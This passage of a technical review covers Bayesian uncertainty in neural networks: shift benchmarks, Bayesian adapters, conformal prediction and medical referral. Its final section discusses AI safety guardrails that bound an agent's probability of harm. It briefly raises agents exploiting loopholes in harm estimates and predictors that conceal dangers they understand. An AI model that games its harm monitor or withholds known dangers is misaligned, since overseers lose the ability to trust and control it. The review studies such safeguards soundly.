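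Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with those of HMC on CIFAR-10 photographs, using total variation. Ensembles of variational and SWAG approximations came closest at every level of corruption, and even single SWAG and dropout models were closer than the deep ensemble. Closeness to HMC is evidence of better inference on clean photographs, but it is weaker evidence on corrupted ones, because HMC's own accuracy falls sharply there and its chains disagree more often. Seligmann and colleagues mention that others have criticised the HMC samples for this disagreement.

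Kristiadi and colleagues also tested their outlier methods on corrupted CIFAR-10. Adding a "none of these" class, their best method for images outside the training classes, gave worse calibration here than their other methods. They suggest that a badly corrupted picture of a cat starts to look like an outlier, so the classifier moves some probability to "none of these" even though "cat" is still correct. A classifier may therefore have to give up some calibration under covariate shift to get better at detecting semantic shift.

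### Bayesian layers and adapters in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Its entropy is hard to interpret in free text, because the probability can be split among several wordings of the same answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the model chooses between a few options, one of which is correct.

Sampling all the weights of a large language model would take too much computation, so researchers make a small part of it Bayesian, such as an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only an adapter, a product of two narrow matrices that is added to them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts a distribution over such an adapter during training and evaluates it on school science questions like those in the training set, on two other sets of science questions (a small shift),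 and on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health (a large shift).

*Bayesian-LoRA* had the best NLL on six of the seven sets and the best accuracy on five of the six shifted ones. A Laplace approximation, fitted after training, had the lowest calibration error (ECE) on the original questions and under the small shift. Under the large shift, *Bayesian-LoRA* had the lowest ECE in computer science (11.1 percentage points), law (16.5) and health (12.9), but not in engineering. The paper concludes that training the distribution together with the adapter gives more robust uncertainty than adding it afterwards.

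The evidence for that is suggestive at best. It comes from the method's own developers, and one of the four large shifts shows the opposite result. A better NLL partly reflects better accuracy, so it doesn't measure uncertainty alone. An error of 16.5 points is still large. If most of it is overconfidence, a model that is 80% sure of its answers on law is right less than two-thirds of the time. The result also seems at odds with that of Seligmann and colleagues, whose mean-field last layers made language models more accurate under shift but no better calibrated. They used a much smaller model and a different part of the network, so both findings could be true.

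Every question in the seven sets has a correct option, so the sets test only covariate shift. A question with no correct option would be equivalent to the shoe, and good calibration on law exams is no evidence of how the model would respond to such a question.

Mixture-of-experts language models have another small component that can be made Bayesian, the router. For each token, the router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and activates only the few with the highest scores. A tiny change in the input can change that selection. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis by Albus Li (2025), replaces the fixed choice with a distribution over routing decisions and tests dropout, SWAG, ensembles and variational methods on a model with 3 billion parameters. Li reports more stable routing, better calibration on familiar questions and better detection of unfamiliar ones.

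Treating only the router this way keeps computation low but limits what the uncertainty can represent, because the sampled models differ in which experts they use while the experts stay fixed. If all the experts that might handle a question learned the same mistake, the sampled models would not disagree about the answer.

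## Acting on the uncertainty in a deployed system

A deployed system has to decide at every input whether to act on its prediction. That decision depends on how probable a bad outcome is, so the uncertainty has to be about the right size as well as higher on unfamiliar inputs.

### From a distribution to a decision

Suppose that harm worth 1,000 occurs if the output leaves the range from −2 to 2, and that stopping costs 10 in the same units. Proceeding has the lower expected cost if

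$$1000 \times \Pr\big(|y| > 2 \mid x, \mathcal{D}\big) < 10,$$

that is, if the probability of leaving the range is below 1%. For a Gaussian predictive distribution with mean zero, only the standard deviation matters.

| Stated standard deviation | Probability of leaving the range | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | 0.06 | Proceed |
| 0.7 | 0.004 | 4 | Proceed |
| 1 | 0.046 | 46 | Stop |
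| 2 | 0.317 | 317 | Stop |

The decision changes from continuing to stopping at a standard deviation of about 0.78. If a method gives 0.3 near the data and 0.6 far away, it ranks the inputs perfectly, but the system never stops because both values are below that threshold.

A threshold on the uncertainty alone would not be a good rule either, because the expected harm also depends on the mean. If the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the expected harm is 159. Noise and disagreement between networks both count towards the total uncertainty, since either can push the output out of range. Distinguishing them becomes useful after the system has stopped, because collecting more data reduces only the disagreement.

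As a third option, the system can ask a person. Suppose that asking incurs a loss of 2 and the person prevents 95% of the harm. The expected loss from asking is then 2 plus 50 times the probability of leaving the range. The system should therefore proceed up to a standard deviation of about 0.65, ask between 0.65 and 1.4, and stop above that. This assumes that the person is as reliable on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.

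The loss from reporting a wrong standard deviation depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the right standard deviation is 0.5 for 99% of inputs and 2 for the unfamiliar 1%, and the system doesn't have the option of asking. A method that reports the right values has an average loss of 0.16 per input. One that always reports 0.5 never stops, and its average loss is 3.2. One that always reports 2 stops every time, and its average loss is 10, so overestimating the standard deviation does about three times as much harm here as underestimating it. Underestimating it is worse if more than about 3% of inputs are unfamiliar.

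The rule also needs a good estimate of a small probability, which a few networks can't provide. Suppose 10% of the networks that fit the data predict an output far outside the range, so the expected harm is about 100. An ensemble of five networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data would include none of that 10% about 59% of the time, and the system would then proceed.

### Why earlier tests do not carry over

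A deployed system has no label for the current input, so it can't determine whether its stated standard deviation of 0.5 is right or should be 2. Evidence of its reliability comes only from earlier tests, in regions of the input space where someone had collected labels.

Even in those places, showing that harm is rare takes many trials. If harm occurred in 1% of cases, 300 independent trials would still pass without any harm about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly 300 harmless trials to argue that the rate is lower. Neighbouring points in one gap are far from independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Results from one region may also not apply to the next. For example, probabilistic backpropagation did best on a curve that was flat in the gap and worst on one that was not. One could let the system act only in regions that have passed calibration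 tests, but then it has to stop everywhere else.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, treat the change between training and use as a separate component of epistemic uncertainty that typically can't be observed. They add that most methods are calibrated only for data from the training distribution, so whether the reported uncertainty rises under a shift depends on the method. Their example is a regression with one input, tested inside and outside the training range. A Gaussian process, a mean-field BNN, an ensemble trained to keep its members different, and a network with conformal intervals (explained below) all gave similar uncertainty bands inside the range but visibly different ones outside it. A developer who tested only inside the range would have no reason to prefer one method to another, although the methods could lead to opposite decisions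 outside it.

Physicists have an advantage in checking calibration because they can often simulate an experiment and so know the right answers. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) write in *VERaiPHY*, a series on validating machine learning in physics, that a narrow uncertainty band is useful only if someone can show that it is calibrated. *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026) infers properties of particle collisions from detector readings, and checks calibration entirely in simulation before analysing any data. It uses the same tests to find how far the posterior can be trusted as the instrument's conditions depart from those in training.

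The spread of the paper's ensemble covers randomness in training, the limited number of simulated events and the network's approximation error, but not detector or physics effects missing from the simulation. The paper includes those as a separate systematic error, and other deployed systems could do the same. In the example above, an independent systematic error of 0.6 raises a stated standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.78, which is just enough to make the system stop. Choosing the 0.6 is difficult because the network can't supply it.

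### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

Medical diagnosis suits the third option, since a doctor can look at the cases the network is unsure about. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Diabetic retinopathy is a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The networks decide from a photograph whether a case threatens the patient's sight. The benchmark removes a share of the images, starting with those the network is least sure about, as if a doctor had taken them over, and scores the network on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the score should rise as more images go to the doctor.

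In one task, the networks were trained on cases up to moderate severity and tested only on severe ones. Referral worked reasonably well. With Monte Carlo dropout, the networks classified every remaining image correctly once about half had been referred, while ordinary training needed a referral rate almost 20 percentage points higher. But the other variational methods did worse than ordinary training. All the severe images also have the same correct label, so a network that called every eye diseased would have scored perfectly. The task therefore tests whether the networks miss severe disease, but we can learn little from it about false alarms.

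In the other task, the networks trained on 35,126 images from the United States and were tested on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a random diseased eye gets a higher score than a random healthy one, and the accuracy, both in percent. ("Healthy" includes mild disease.)

| Method | US, AUC: none referred | US, AUC: 70% referred | India, AUC: none | India, AUC: 70% | India, accuracy: none | India, accuracy: 70% |
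|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.7 |

Without referral, every method has a higher AUC in India than in the United States. Essentially all of them pass the British health service's minimum standard on the Indian images, while only the dropout networks pass it on the American ones. But for most methods the AUC falls sharply once the uncertain cases are referred, and Band and colleagues conclude that referring patients by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. Someone who checked only the results without referral would miss this and conclude that the networks were ready for use in India.

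Measured by AUC, referral based on uncertainty did worse than random referral, which would leave the AUC about the same. Measured by accuracy, dropout did slightly better than random on the Indian images. Referring 70% of them leaves about 104 wrong diagnoses among the rest, compared with 116 with random referral. On the American images, referral using dropout's uncertainty cuts the error rate among the remaining cases from 9.1% to 1.9%. A low AUC with fairly high accuracy would occur if the network confidently called most of the remaining eyes healthy and some of those eyes were diseased. These missed cases are the most dangerous errors, because no doctor sees the images.

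Mean-field inference was the least accurate of the four methods on American images, but in India its referrals halved the error rate. A hospital therefore could not have chosen the right method from the American results. Mean-field inference is still not a generally good method far from the training data, given its failures in gaps in that data.

The benchmark is also somewhat easier than real use, because it ranks all the Indian images by uncertainty and refers a fixed share, which requires having the whole set. A clinic that receives patients one at a time has to fix a threshold in advance. If it picks the threshold that refers 20% of American patients, the share referred in India could be much lower, which would let more errors through, or much higher, which would add to the doctors' workload.

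### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of adjusting intervals that doesn't rely on a prior or on good inference. It can be applied to any regression method that gives a mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, including a BNN:

1. Set aside $n$ points with known outputs that play no part in training.
2. Compute the score $|y - m(x)|/s(x)$ for each of them.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up.
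4. At a new input, report the interval $m(x) \pm q\,s(x)$.

The new output then satisfies

$$\Pr\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

provided that the $n$ old points and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that putting them in a different order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof takes one step. If the points are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the probability that it is among the $k$ smallest is at least $k/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration points and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 95.

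If a BNN's standard deviations are three times too small everywhere, $q$ comes out at about 5.9 instead of 2, which corrects the intervals. But the conformal guarantee holds only on average over inputs, and only if new inputs resemble the calibration data. Haußmann and colleagues stress that it doesn't hold at a fixed input or control what happens outside the range of the calibration data. A BNN's exact predictive distribution has the right coverage at every input, however far it is from the training data, but only on average over functions drawn from the prior.

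The conformal guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the error rate can be higher on the inputs where the system acts. Suppose the system proceeds whenever its 99% conformal interval lies within the safe range, which happens for 10% of inputs. The guarantee allows 1% of all outputs to fall outside their intervals, and all of these could be among the inputs on which the system proceeds. Up to 10% of the decisions to proceed could then cause harm, even if every assumption behind the guarantee holds.

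A weaker coverage guarantee can still hold when the distribution shifts. If the distribution of new points is a total variation distance $d$ from that of the calibration points, no event's probability changes by more than $d$, so coverage is still at least $1 - \delta - d$. For example, if 20% of the new points come from a region that the calibration set doesn't include and the rest are distributed as before, $d$ is 0.2 and 95% intervals cover at least 75% of the outputs. But coverage can then be 95% on familiar inputs and zero in the new region. For the new region alone, $d$ is 1, so the bound is negative and guarantees no coverage.

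In the earlier Gaussian process example, the approximation gave a standard deviation of 0.30 at the far input instead of 1.02. If its standard deviations were accurate near the data, where the calibration points lie, the conformal step leaves them unchanged, and the 95% interval at the far input contains the output only 44% of the time, averaged over functions from the prior. Reweighting the calibration points can help if we know how much more common each kind of input has become, but not with kinds of input that the calibration set lacks.

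### Bounding the probability of harm from an AI agent

In AI safety, the decision is often whether to let a capable AI system carry out an action. Researchers see several uses for Bayesian uncertainty here, including detecting where a learned concept stops being valid. Suppose a system has learned from examples to rate how good a situation is for people, and another part searches for situations with high ratings. The search may end far from the examples, where the ratings mean little, and wide error bars could serve as a warning.

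This use is limited because disagreement between networks shows whether the same training leads to the same answer, but not whether the training examples expressed the right concept. Searching for highly rated options also tends to pick out those whose error bars are wrong. If an uncertainty check wrongly passes one bad option in 1,000, a search that tries 1,000 independent bad options has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes.

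In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek a safety guarantee rather than a warning. They consider a guardrail that computes the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. They assume a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm, and a posterior over those theories. The posterior average can be too low if the true theory has little weight, so they look for a plausible theory that gives a higher probability of harm than the true one.

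Suppose that an alarm sounded in every harmful case in the data. Under one theory, actions are harmful when the alarm sounds. Under another, they are harmful when a certain hidden danger is present. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the data never change their relative weight. Suppose the alarm theory has 99.5% of the weight and the danger theory, which is true, has 0.5%. The system then considers an action when the danger is present but the alarm is silent. The averaged probability of harm is 0.5%, so under the cost rule above the system takes the action, which is certain to cause harm.

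The main result of Bengio and colleagues covers this case. Their method ranks the theories by posterior weight and forms a set from those that each have at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of themselves and all theories ranked above them. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory stays in the set at all times. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability, for every action and situation. In the example, with $\delta = 0.05$, any $\alpha$ below 0.00025 keeps the danger theory in the set, and the guardrail rejects the action.

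The bound doesn't require the situation to resemble the data. A simpler result in the same paper covers independent observations from one distribution, but it assumes that any two theories predict different observations, which excludes theories that differ only where there are no data. The more general result is therefore the relevant one for inputs far from the data.

Critics of such guarantees answer that a Bayesian model is only as reliable far from its training data as its prior. If the prior is that of an ordinary neural network, they expect the posterior, like an ensemble, to consist largely of networks that rely on the alarm. If a better prior exists, they ask why one couldn't train an ordinary network to match it. Defenders reply that an ensemble might have to be enormous to represent the posterior equally well, and that theorems are easier to prove for an explicitly Bayesian method.

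The critics are right about the averaged prediction, but the bound requires only that the prior give the true theory enough weight, not that it be well calibrated. This is still a severe condition when there are many theories. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio describes a prior that gives a theory of description length $L$ a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, and assumes that the theories considered include the correct one, or at least the best one humans could construct. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would have a weight of about $10^{-301}$. With $\alpha$ below that weight, the set would include almost any theory that the data had not decisively refuted, and at least one of them would probably predict harm for nearly every action.

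The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this overcaution on a small scale. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions whose rewards depend on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent can compute the exact posterior over all 1,024 theories, one of which is true. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain posterior average, so the bound brought no clear practical gain even under these ideal conditions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, together with the errors of approximate inference and the risk that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the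 estimate of harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in natural language. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems that are safe by design, presented the work as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

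The 2024 bound concerned the probability of harm under the true theory. The 2026 theorem instead uses the posterior to measure harm, and bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause harm, as they might if the predictor had acquired goals of its own. The paper concedes that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a misspecified model. It leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. The critics' objection about the prior therefore still stands. The new argument is aimed mainly at systems that understand a danger but don't report it, which worry some of the critics more than confused systems do.

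*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to the option of asking a person. Its agent starts from a universal prior, which covers an extremely broad class of possible environments, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its epistemic uncertainty indicates that pursuing its goal is risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger a given event before a mentor has, provided the event has a simple enough description, and that the agent's average performance eventually matches that of the best mentor. These guarantees apply to an idealised agent, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. Any such approximation would need accurate uncertainty estimates in situations new to both the agent and the mentor, where the practical methods for neural networks are least reliable.
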